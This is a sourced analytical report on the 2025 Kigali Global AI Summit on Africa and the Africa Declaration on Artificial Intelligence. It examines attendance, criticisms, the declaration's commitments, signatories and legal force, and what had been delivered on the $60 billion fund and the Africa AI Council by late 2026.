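# The Kigali Global AI Summit on Africa and the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence

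## The Kigali summit: who convened it and who came

The Global AI Summit on Africa was a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 and 4 April 2025. Heads of state, ministers and UN officials met company executives, investors and researchers to discuss how African countries could use, fund and govern AI. The meeting ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a joint statement whose commitments include a $60 billion fund.

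### The institutions

The African Union (AU) is the continental organisation of 55 member states, and its Commission is its executive secretariat. Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments and partners for digital policy, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs its board. It has 40 member countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), led by Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is the UN agency for digital technologies.

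Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) organised the summit in Kigali. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, uses the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the current wave of digital and biological technologies, and it launched a network of such centres in 2017. Crystal Rugege told Brookings (2024) that she had come to Rwanda to set up a campus for Carnegie Mellon University and left that post in 2020 to found the Rwandan centre. The network had 19 independent centres by the time of the summit, according to C4IR Rwanda's invitation leaflet, *Global AI Summit on Africa*.

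These bodies are closely linked. Bogdan-Martin and an AU commissioner co-chaired the Smart Africa steering committee that backed a continental AI council around the time of the summit, as the digital-policy organisation CIPESA recorded in *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. In July 2026 Kagame became co-chair of an ITU commission on AI, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Smart Africa and the ITU are therefore not disinterested outsiders when they praise Rwandan initiatives.

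### Earlier summits and the AU strategy

Governments had met at three international AI summits before Kigali. They concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 gave more attention to economic benefits and access, and its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* lists Kigali among the "next AI milestones".

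The AU also had its own policy, the Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, which sets common aims for using AI in development and managing the risks but does not bind member states. African technology ministers had endorsed it that June, as Onukwue reported in *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* (2025).

### Hosts, programme and speakers

The fullest record of the summit is its own web page, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), as it stood on 6 April 2025. Yorktown Solutions, acting for the Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, sent a printout of the page to the US Department of Justice, because US law requires firms that represent foreign governments to file the material they distribute.

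C4IR Rwanda and the Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosted the summit in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. They had first planned it for 8 and 9 October 2024, according to an allAfrica report from that August. The theme, which did not change, was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend: Reimagining Economic Opportunities for Africa's Workforce". A demographic dividend is the economic gain a country can make while a large share of its population is of working age. According to the World Economic Forum, by 2035 more young people will join the workforce each year in Africa than in the rest of the world combined. The organisers divided the discussion into seven areas: people, infrastructure, data, AI models, AI applications, entrepreneurship and governance.

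Rugege and Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, opened the first morning. The programme then listed remarks by Bill Gates and a conversation that included Paula Ingabire and Bosun Tijani, the technology ministers of Rwanda and Nigeria, followed by a presidential panel. The panel was to consist of Kagame, President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo, the AU Commission's chairperson Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Kenya's Prime Cabinet Secretary Musalia Mudavadi, Bogdan-Martin, and Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of Cassava Technologies and a co-chair of the summit. Parallel afternoon sessions covered data, young people, health, farming and technologies such as quantum computing. The head of the non-profit Partnership on AI took part in a panel on AI governance at the closing ceremony, according to the organisation's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025).

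The programme lists the speakers the organisers announced, but some of them did not come to Kigali. allAfrica (2025) reported that Gates spoke "virtually". Kagame and Mataboge spoke in Kigali, and The New Times reported their remarks in *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI Summit*. Kagame also met Bogdan-Martin and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, on the sidelines, according to The New Times' *Kagame meets with ITU boss, UN envoy on digital technologies*. Maxwell Gomera (2025) described contributions by Ingabire, Tijani, Mudavadi and Masiyiwa in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, written for the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

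C4IR Rwanda billed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for remarks in an afternoon session. It also listed Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, James Manyika, a senior vice-president there, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. These announcements do not establish that any of the four travelled to Rwanda, or whether Altman's remarks were live.

C4IR Rwanda's *Partnership Proposal*, a prospectus for sponsors, offered packages from $40,000 to more than $600,000, and the larger ones included a speaking role. This is ordinary practice at conferences, but it means that a company's presence on the programme may reflect its budget as much as its standing.

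### Counting the delegates

Published attendance figures range from 1,000 people and 45 countries to 2,000 people and 97 countries. Tracing each figure to its source resolves most of the discrepancy.

The figure of 1,000 participants predates the summit. allAfrica printed it in August 2024, and C4IR Rwanda repeated it as the planned size in both the leaflet and the prospectus. Onukwue wrote of "more than 1,000" the day before the opening, and The New Times used much the same number during the meeting. None of these can be a final count. After the event, the Ethiopian news agency's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council* (2025) gave over 1,000 participants from 95 countries, and the World Economic Forum's article has nearly the same. The figure of 45 countries appears in *President Kagame tells Africa to embrace AI at global AI summit* (2025), from Focus Gaming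 News, a trade site for the gambling industry.

Other sources reported about twice as many participants. CIPESA reported 2,000 from 97 countries, and CIO Africa's *Why GAISAfrica2025 Was Africa's AI Inflection Point* (2025) gives a figure of over 2,000 delegates. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, a UNDP article by Ochieng (2025), refers to both "thousands of delegates" and "more than 1,000 participants".

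The summit drew over 2,000 delegates, over 1,000 of them international, along with over 400 students and young innovators, and 97 nationalities were represented, according to the organisers' figures as copied by Mitchell Baker, a veteran of the Firefox browser project who spoke at the summit. The stored copy of the organisers' page has lost its layout and appears to list "2000+" international delegates and "1000+" delegates in total. These two labels are almost certainly swapped, since the total includes the international delegates.

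About 2,000 delegates most likely attended, around half of them from abroad. Press reports of 1,000 probably repeat either the original target or the number from abroad. The figures of 95 and 97 look like two versions of one count, and the figure of 45 is an outlier that is best not used.

CIPESA reported the number of nationalities at the summit as the number of countries represented, but a French engineer who lives in Kigali would add a nationality without adding a French delegation. All the detailed figures come from the organisers, who had reason to want a large number. The number of governments matters more for judging a political declaration. Onukwue expected cabinet officials from about 20 African countries, well under half of the AU's membership.

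### Absences

Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, was on the programme as a panellist. In *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) reported a "notable absence" of prominent funders of African AI, particularly development agencies from Europe and North America. Few AU staff came apart from Youssouf and Mataboge. Okolo linked both gaps to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the M23 armed group had seized the eastern cities of Goma and Bukavu early in 2025. Canada and other governments accused Rwanda's army of supporting M23.

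Okolo inferred this from attending the summit and did not cite a delegate list or a statement from anyone who stayed away.

Official documents support part of it. On 25 February 2025, Britain announced that it would "cease high-level attendance at events hosted by the Government of Rwanda" (UK Government, *UK Statement on response to the situation in Eastern DRC*). The summit was such an event, since a Rwandan ministry co-hosted it. A week later, Canada said it would review its participation in international events in Rwanda (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement by Ministers Joly, Hussen and Ng on Rwanda's involvement*, 2025). Rwanda rejected the British measures as punitive and said it was unreasonable to expect the country to compromise its national security (Rwanda's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Rwanda Regrets Measures by the UK*, 2025).

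But the British measure covered senior figures, not the programme officers an aid agency would normally send to a technology conference, and the Canadian one was only a review. Shrinking aid budgets could have had the same effect. Gates said in the video address that some countries were cutting their commitments to global health and development. The inference is weaker still for the AU, since the Commission's chairperson and the responsible commissioner both came, which would be unlikely in a boycott. Some funders also took part. The programme had speakers from the Gates Foundation, the Mastercard Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, and UNDP sent its resident representatives from four countries.

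Some civil-society groups objected more to the topics the summit covered than to its guest list. *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation* (Obia, 2025) describes a webinar that researchers and practitioners held on 31 March, in response to the summit, on how the public could take part in shaping AI. An open statement to the summit's co-chairs followed. According to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Africa 2026*, the statement's drafters felt that the summit had not properly covered decent AI jobs, public participation in governance, or resources for participatory development. The statement had only 25 signatories when CIPESA publicised it in *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025).

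### The dispute over hype and infrastructure

To justify the summit, the organisers forecast on the programme page that by 2030 AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy, with half a million new jobs a year and 11 million fewer people in poverty. CIPESA reported that speakers at an independent webinar on the eve of the summit criticised the $2.9 trillion figure, arguing that African countries had neither made AI policy inclusively nor invested in an AI workforce.

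More basically, the $2.9 trillion may be the size of Africa's whole economy rather than the gain from AI. Onukwue and The New Times both gave what looks like the same estimate as a 3 per cent rise in Africa's annual GDP, *to* $2.9 trillion, which would be a gain of about $84 billion a year. The organisers' wording makes the gain more than thirty times larger and leaves unclear whether it is annual or cumulative. Both outlets also quoted a Google projection of $30 billion for sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, and in August 2024 C4IR Rwanda itself had spoken of at least an additional 6 per cent of GDP. Using the $2.9 trillion figure as evidence would require checking how it was originally calculated.

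Okolo's broader objection was to the summit's "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve problems whose causes are social or political. Her best evidence was a report handed out at a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University. It called AI "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". Okolo pointed out that technology companies gain from such claims, because African governments are likely to be their largest customers on the continent. The part of her essay that relied on the limits of AI systems in mid-2025 has dated quickly, but the companies still have a conflict of interest, and a capable system still does little for a clinic without electricity.

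In African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the Cape Town consultancy Signal Risk, doubted that Africa had the capacity to focus on AI while it still lacked sufficient telephone and electricity networks. Ndhlovu said "we need to deal with developmental and basic infrastructure problems" before the "grand technical plans".

Two people who took part in the summit defended it in the same article. Bilal Mateen, a moderator at the summit and chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, conceded that no single event would solve everything but thought such meetings kept up momentum. He also saw value in African leaders setting the agenda after a run of summits in rich countries. Darlington Akogo, a speaker at the summit and founder of minoHealth AI Labs in Accra, said that participants had identified computing as Africa's biggest challenge.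 Both took Cassava's plan for an African data centre with Nvidia chips as a sign of progress, though the centre had been announced and was not yet operating.

Their reply does not fully answer Ndhlovu's point. More computing capacity does not supply more electricity, and it could leave less for everyone else. Kagame was closer to Ndhlovu's position than the summit's defenders were. In the opening speech he warned that Africa would struggle to use AI without fast internet and stable power, and said that the strategy should be to "build a stronger foundation for connectivity". But Ndhlovu would build the foundations before adopting AI, while Kagame wanted to do both at the same time.

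Which of them is right depends largely on whether spending on AI adds to basic infrastructure or competes with it. Okolo allowed that it might add to it, because AI needs power stations, cables and schools, which would be worth having even if the AI boom collapsed. Gomera stressed the competition. He wrote that a mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and that the money spent training a group of AI engineers could have built schools or trained health workers. He wanted African countries to confine AI to problems such as food security, disease outbreaks and the high cost of moving goods, rather than abstain from it. Kagame made a similar point later in 2025 at the Transform Africa Summit in Guinea, saying that success would depend not only on speed but "also on which problems we choose to apply it to" (paulkagame.rw, 2025).

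## What the Africa Declaration commits its signatories to do

The signatories of the declaration that closed the summit promise data centres, training, open data, a fund and new institutions, but nothing on electricity. The declaration does not settle whether AI or basic infrastructure should come first. It is five pages long including the French version, according to *A is for Africa*, a summary by the South African law firm Deneys. C4IR Rwanda published the declaration as a PDF. AI Expo Africa, a trade event, reprinted the English version with the list of signatories as *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

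### Drafting

Qhala, a Nairobi technology company founded in 2019, "facilitated" the text with Smart Africa and C4IR Rwanda, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. This account comes from Qhala's press release. TechArena published the fullest copy, *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025), in a section for company-supplied material. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) and ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* repeat the account, so the three articles are effectively one source.

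Qhala credited more than 50 countries with a "cumulative effort" but did not explain what they contributed. Their officials may have negotiated the wording, commented on a draft or only received the finished text. This matters because a ministry is more likely to remember wording it helped negotiate.

Much of the declaration's content already existed, and Partnership on AI described it as pooling components of earlier AU, Smart Africa and UN frameworks. Other parts match events that Qhala ran in connection with the summit. More than 100 researchers at its colloquium discussed data, computing, talent, markets and governance, which are five of the declaration's seven headings. The colloquium also endorsed a scientific panel. Qhala held a workshop on regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision) with Google and the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA),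 the project for a single African market, and the declaration includes an AfCFTA sandbox. These overlaps don't prove that Qhala wrote those passages, since it might equally have built the events around a draft.

### Principles and objectives

The preamble aligns the declaration with the AU's AI strategy, data policy framework and cybersecurity convention, with Smart Africa's AI blueprint, and with the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. It also refers to the outcomes of the Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris summits.

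The Declaration then sets out three principles. AI in Africa should benefit all communities and reflect the continent's own priorities, values and cultures. Safeguards must prevent harm and protect privacy, transparency and explainability (people's ability to find out why a system produced a given result). Governments should work with each other and with companies to invest in domestic capabilities.

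The signatories then set themselves three objectives: to use AI to make African economies more innovative and competitive, to make Africa a global leader in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption", and to foster responsible design, use and governance of AI. The declaration doesn't say how to measure any of these, so nobody could show whether Africa had become such a leader. It is more useful to test whether the signatories have met their commitments.

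### Five questions for each commitment

Readers can assess any promise in the declaration by asking who must act, what would count as fulfilling it, when it is due, how it will be funded, and who will check.

The declaration sets no deadlines or national contributions, and the only sum in it is the $60 billion for the fund. Signatories don't have to report on their progress, and no body is responsible for checking it. Crystal Rugege, the organiser who unveiled the declaration, did ask participants to make sure that "next time we meet, we are reporting on progress", according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*.

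The commitments differ more in who must act and what would count as done.

| Heading | Commitment | Wording | Who must act | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | AI practitioners, courses and PhD programmes | "shall develop" | Signatories together | Unclear: no target numbers |
| Talent | African AI Scientific Panel | "endorse" | Nobody named | A panel with members and published work |
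| Data | Framework for open data sets and models | "shall establish" | Signatories together | A published framework |
| Compute infrastructure | Regional data centres | "shall establish" | Signatories together | Working centres on a shared network, number not set |
| Market | "Africa-first" procurement | "shall adopt" | Each government, in practice | A preference in purchasing rules |
| Investment | $60 billion Africa AI Fund | "will be established" | Nobody named | A fund with $60 billion of capital |
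| Governance | National AI policies | "shall support adopting" | Signatories together | Unclear: support could mean very little |
| Institutional cooperation | Africa AI Council | "endorse" | Smart Africa's steering committee | A council that meets |

Some projects that may help to fulfil the declaration would probably have gone ahead without it. Cassava announced its data-centre investment in March 2025, before the summit, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025). The Gates Foundation had just announced "AI Scaling Hubs" for African countries when the signatories promised "incubation and scaling hubs".

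### What the signatories say they "shall" do

The Africa Declaration uses its firmest wording in the sections on talent, data, compute infrastructure and market, always with "we" as the subject. Fifty-two governments jointly promise regional data centres, but no single government has to host or pay for one.

On talent, the signatories promise AI curricula for young people at all levels, university courses that teach globally competitive skills, stronger PhD programmes, and training to make citizens aware of AI's benefits and risks. The text sets no target number of students, teachers or doctorates, so a government could add one module to the school timetable and say it had started, and nobody could prove that it had fallen short.

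The main data commitment is to a framework for open data sets and open AI models, with health care, farming, education and climate adaptation as priorities. The signatories also promise common data formats, exchange protocols and encryption standards, and practices that protect consumers and intellectual property. They could meet the first commitment by writing the framework, without releasing any data. A harder problem is that they also promise, under the same heading, to "safeguard African data" and to secure "equitable benefits", while anyone can use open data, including a foreign company that gives nothing back. Qubit Hub reported a proposal that AI producers should pay for African data, which would be hard to combine with giving it away. The declaration has no rule for choosing between the two aims.

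The computing commitments are the most expensive and among the most strongly worded. The signatories "shall ensure" the deployment of sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity located in and controlled from the countries that use it. They also promise universities, research centres and startups affordable access to high-performance computing, which combines many powerful processors to work on large problems. A fast continental network is to link the regional data centres.

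The terms "sovereign" and "regional" are in tension. One centre in each region of the continent would satisfy the wording, but most countries would then depend on machines in a neighbouring state, under that state's laws. That may be sensible for a small country, but it is a different kind of sovereignty from owning the machines, and the text does not define "sovereign". It also does not specify what price would be "affordable". Qubit Hub cites a UNDP estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs, and a later survey on the same basis could show whether access had improved.

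The promise of "Africa-first" procurement is the easiest to check. Governments write their own purchasing rules, so each could act alone, and anyone could look up whether the rules now favour African suppliers. But the declaration does not define an African supplier. Cassava has a Zimbabwean founder but uses chips from Nvidia, an American company. The local subsidiary of an American cloud provider may employ mostly Africans. A ministry could plausibly count either as African, and a loose enough definition would let it keep buying as before.

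### The fund without a founder

The wording changes under the investment heading, where the $60 billion fund "will be established" with no mention of who will establish it. The capital is to be public, private and philanthropic, in unstated proportions. No government pledged a sum in the text, but some reports, such as *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (Werner, 2025), presented the fund as a promise of money. In Kigali, Rugege spoke more cautiously of "ambitions to raise" it.

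The declaration refers to "leveraging" capital and to "catalytic" investment, which both usually mean using a smaller amount of public or charitable money to attract private investors. So the 52 states are plainly not expected to provide the full $60 billion, which would cost each about $1.15 billion if split equally. The declaration does not say how much public or charitable money would be needed, which is the question that matters most to a finance ministry.

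A failure to raise the money would also affect commitments under the other headings. The fund is supposed to invest in infrastructure, companies, training and research, which covers most of what the signatories promise elsewhere, and the text identifies no other source of money for any of it.

### What they only endorse or support

Elsewhere the signatories approve of something without committing to do it. They "endorse" the Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee, which at least puts someone in charge. Qhala's press release more tentatively described the endorsement as "in principle". It added that a roadmap for the council would follow at the Transform Africa Summit later in 2025, which was the nearest thing to a deadline but was not in the declaration.

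The council's task is to shape Africa's position in the global AI economy with experts from government, business, civil society and universities. It has no mandate to monitor the signatories. Qubit Hub reports that discussions at a UN side event later in 2025 included a call for "AI observatories" under the council to track implementation, which suggests that nobody had yet been assigned to do this.

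The Africa Declaration provides even less support for the scientific panel and does not specify its size, budget, host or appointing body. The panel's members are to "advocate for" research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in Africa, which is a smaller task than doing that research or assessing it on a schedule.

Under governance, the signatories "shall support adopting" responsible national AI policies in line with the AU strategy, but they do not undertake to adopt one. They also support a continent-wide platform for sharing policy toolkits and good practice, and will promote regional cooperation, including rules for moving data across borders. The commitment on national policies is oddly weaker than the one on a continental network of data centres, even though a government can write a policy with a few officials and no new hardware.

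### Legal force

Parts of the declaration look like a treaty. It uses "shall", the usual verb for a treaty obligation, and "ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect" signed it at the end. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, an entry in a database of government measures, classes it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement". *The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, goes further, calling it "not merely a statement of intent". But it then describes the declaration as a collective assertion of Africa's place in the global AI order, which is a political claim rather than a legal one.

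The declaration has no ratification step, no date of entry into force, and no procedure for disputes or withdrawal. Some treaties bind states on signature alone, so the missing ratification clause does not settle the declaration's legal status by itself. Together with the lack of deadlines, contributions and reporting, however, it strongly suggests that the declaration is a political commitment, which a government could probably break without violating any law.

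The declaration also did not go through the AU's own procedures. The AU's Executive Council adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) at a regular session, whereas in Kigali the AU was one of the signatories. Even that strategy is not binding. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as the first binding international agreement on AI. The convention had only 16 signatories by July 2025, none of them African. This suggests that binding language can deter countries from signing, though the comparison is not quite fair because a European body drafted the convention.

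The remaining pressure on governments to keep their commitments is political, and earlier AI declarations set a poor precedent. Okolo noted that there had been little transparency about how governments carried out those declarations, including the one from Bletchley Park, or what happened to the funding announced in them.

### The complaint that the text is "fluffy"

Steve Mbego, writing for CIO Africa, called the declaration bold and comprehensive but also "very, very fluffy in parts". In *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence /La Déclaration Africaine sur l'Intelligence Artificielle*, the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025) quoted this and partly disagreed. Backer acknowledged that the text offers a bit of everything, but called this "both necessary and to be expected". Backer thought the project might give African states room to develop AI that the larger powers do not entirely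 dominate, and said the next task was to fulfil it.

This is a good defence of the declaration's breadth, since Morocco, Somalia and Mauritius have very different needs, and a text detailed enough to suit one of them would not suit the others. It is a weaker defence of the vagueness, because the signatories could have kept every broad aim and still agreed, without sharing a policy, to meet in two years, each publish a page on what they had done, and put one institution in charge of raising the fund. Mbego is therefore right to complain about the missing dates and duties, but not about the range of subjects.

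According to iAfrica (2026), the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, argued in a 2026 report that African governments were writing AI strategies faster than they were building the institutions to implement them.

### Who signed

The published list has 54 entries: 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), a newsletter from the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, gives the same breakdown.

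Three of the AU's 55 members are missing from the list: the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. The "Republic of the Congo" on the list is the DRC's smaller neighbour, whose capital is Brazzaville. C4IR Rwanda had billed Tanzania's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, as a speaker, but that does not show that his government meant to sign. The list does not explain the absences. The war in eastern Congo is a possible reason for the DRC's absence, but without a statement from either government that is a guess, and it would not explain Tanzania's.

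Some sources give other counts. The broadcaster KBC reported 54 African signatories (Owili, in *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*), and DDG wrote of 54 states in addition to the AU and Smart Africa. Both probably mistook 54 signatories for 54 countries. Werner wrote that all 55 AU members signed, which conflicts with the list. The Lawyers Hub's count of "52 of 54" nations is consistent with the list, because the usual count of 54 African countries leaves out the Sahrawi Republic.

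Okolo's figure of 49 states is harder to dismiss because she was at the summit, and she and Raji repeated it in 2026, citing C4IR Rwanda. But TechArena and The Star reported 54 signatories within a week of the summit, so there is no evidence that the list grew later. This report uses the figure of 52.

The list gives the countries but not the names or offices of the people who signed for them, so it does not show at what level each government made its commitment. Qhala counted just over 20 African leaders at the launch, fewer than half the number of states.

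### Risk

The declaration treats risk mainly as a matter of rights, data and fairness. Besides the general principle on safeguards, the signatories promise privacy and encryption standards, consumer protection, cybersecurity for data centres, and public education about AI's risks. The scientific panel would promote research on those risks. The AU strategy is more detailed, and Okolo and Raji list its four groups of risk: environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias and discrimination, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values such as disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. The declaration does not set out these four groups, though a national policy that followed the strategy would cover them all.

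The Declaration contains nothing on testing advanced models before release, although Digital Policy Alert files it under "design and testing standards". It also has no system for reporting incidents and does not mention loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It refers to the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems, but the reference creates no duty.

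Some of these omissions are understandable, since no company in the signatory states was training frontier models in April 2025. The lack of incident reporting is harder to justify, because it is as useful to a country that buys AI as to one that builds it. If a foreign diagnostic system fails in a hospital in Lusaka, the declaration provides no channel for warning a hospital in Nairobi that uses the same system. The knowledge-sharing platform could carry such warnings, but the signatories describe it only as a place for policy toolkits, sandboxes and good practice.

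## What has been delivered: the $60 billion fund, the Africa AI Council and other commitments

By early December 2026, twenty months after the signing, the Africa AI Council had 15 members and had met in person. The $60 billion fund still had no known money, manager or start date. Companies were building or planning AI data centres in several African countries, but for their own customers and with their own investors' money.

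### The fund on paper

The Africa AI Fund is meant to finance infrastructure, companies, training and research, but the declaration does not name anyone to run it or pay into it. It also does not specify the fund's legal form, which could be a company, a trust or an account at a development bank. The fund could also be only a label for many separate investments, in which case it could reach $60 billion by counting money that would have been invested anyway.

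Searches up to early December 2026 found no pledge to the $60 billion fund, no host institution and no launch. A government or foundation may have made a commitment that the press missed. But anyone raising a fund of this size would have to advertise it to investors, so the lack of reports is some evidence that none of this has happened.

The few direct reports agree that the fund had made little concrete progress. Soon after the summit, CIPESA (2025) called it "prospective". In January 2026 it was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). In May 2025, a Senegalese official had told reporters to expect nothing concrete before the next AU summit, because it was unclear how the fund would be governed.

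News Ghana is not a fully reliable source. It listed the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the signatories, and it called the council's structure unclear two months after Smart Africa had named the members. It also said the council oversees the fund, a role the declaration does not give it. However, its account of the fund fits the other evidence.

Some reports mistake forecasts for the fund's goals. An analysis on allAfrica said the fund sought to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. Both figures come from the forecast for AI in general that C4IR Rwanda put in the summit programme. Neither is in the declaration, so it would be wrong to judge the fund against them.

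### Whether $60 billion is realistic

African governments are badly placed to pay for much of the $60 billion fund. News Ghana cited African Development Bank figures that put average public debt at 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. An equal split would cost each signatory state $1.15 billion, which is roughly the annual economic output of São Tomé and Príncipe. Private investors have not been spending on this scale either. African startups raised a little over $200 million in AI-related funding in two years, about one three-hundredth of the target.

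News Ghana puts Africa's annual funding shortfall for infrastructure of all kinds at $68 billion to $100 billion, so the entire $60 billion fund would not cover one year's gap.

Timothy Laku, a technology executive writing for CIO Africa, answered doubters by saying that "Africa has done this before", and gave the African Development Fund as an example. That fund is a fair precedent for the size of the ambition, but the African Development Bank Group manages it under a founding agreement, and donor governments, most of them outside Africa, pledge new money to it every few years. The Africa AI Fund has no bank, founding agreement or pledging round. Laku also wrote that public, private and philanthropic stakeholders backed the Africa AI Fund, but he did not name any of them.

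News Ghana reported that a Moroccan government representative was reassured that the fund had at least been costed. But the declaration gives only a total, with no breakdown by purpose.

### Money that belongs to other projects

Several other sums appear in news about African AI, and readers could easily mistake them for part of the fund. Money should count towards the $60 billion only if somebody has pledged it to the fund or the fund has paid it out. None of the sums in this table is known to meet either condition.

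| Project | Amount | Stage in late 2026 | Compared with $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | $7.5 million over three years | Agreement signed in 2025 | 0.0125% |
| Cassava's five-country plan | $720 million | One site reported running | 1.2% |
| Egyptian AI data centre | $1 billion | Agreement to build | 1.7% |
| Cassava's purchase of more chips | Up to $1 billion | Talks with investors | 1.7% |
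| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Preparing for the first five countries | 16.7% |
| Adesina's proposed fund | $10 billion | Proposal | 16.7% |

Adding up the rows would not give a meaningful total because some may overlap. For example, the chips that Cassava wants to buy may be part of its five-country plan, and some may go to Egypt.

Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, and Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation signed an agreement for the **AI Scaling Hub** in Kigali. The hub is meant to help AI tools for health care, farming and education spread beyond small trials. African Business reported that the foundation's contribution was $7.5 million. CIPESA wrote that the foundation was investing in such centres in four African countries. Four grants of $7.5 million would total $30 million, or 0.05% of the $60 billion fund. The Rwandan hub may well count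 towards the declaration's separate promise of such hubs.

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the **AI 10 Billion Initiative** at the Nairobi AI Forum in February 2026. A UNDP team visited the bank in October to move it from launch to delivery (UNDP, 2026). The partners plan to study each country's opportunities, prepare projects for financing and bring investors together. They will start with five countries and want to reach twenty by the end of 2027. The initiative is not itself a $10 billion fund. The partners argue that governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital, and that it needs "a shared focus".

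At $1 billion a year, the initiative would need 60 years to direct $60 billion. Its partners also hope to contribute to 25 million jobs, but that is only $400 of investment per job, so "contribute" must be meant very loosely. Still, unlike the Africa AI Fund, the initiative has a bank backing it and a deadline by which the countries can be counted.

In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, called for a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund as the core of a larger $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Someone with his experience would have had less reason to propose a new fund if the Kigali one had been working, although the two could in principle coexist.

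### Cassava's data centres

Of these projects, the one by Cassava Technologies has the clearest evidence of working equipment. The company planned an "AI factory", a data centre designed to train and run AI models. African Business reported a target date of June 2025 for South Africa, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow.

Cassava seems to have missed that date. In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) still wrote only that Cassava had announced plans to build the factory. In March 2026 the company was "deploying" it in South Africa, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. By November 2026 the Cape Town site was running at full capacity, according to a Bloomberg report that Popa (2026) summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*. This suggests real demand,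 though a small site takes less demand to fill.

*Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) gives figures of 12,000 chips and $720 million for the five-country plan, which works out to $60,000 per chip. Cassava probably still has to buy many of the chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the company was asking investors in the Middle East and the United States for up to $1 billion, mostly for chips, and that the talks might fail. Cassava declined to comment.

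On 8 September 2026, Cassava, Vodafone Business and the Egyptian firm Elsewedy Electric signed agreements to build an AI data centre in Egypt with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, as Williams (2026) reported in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*. Cassava's press release that day was titled *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, which could easily be mistaken for news that the centre was already operating.

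Darlington Akogo and Bilal Mateen welcomed Cassava's plan at the time of the summit, and they were right that it would lead to something. But the signatories can take little credit for the plan, because it is older than the declaration.

### How the Africa AI Council came about

Smart Africa announced the creation of the Africa AI Council three times in ten months, first on 4 February 2025 at a meeting on AI for Africa in Rabat, Morocco. There it promised to name the council's 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa's AI Future* (Benamara, 2025). C4IR Rwanda and Qhala, the company that helped to produce the declaration, were to help set up the council's secretariat. Qhala had raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation for the council's strategic plan.

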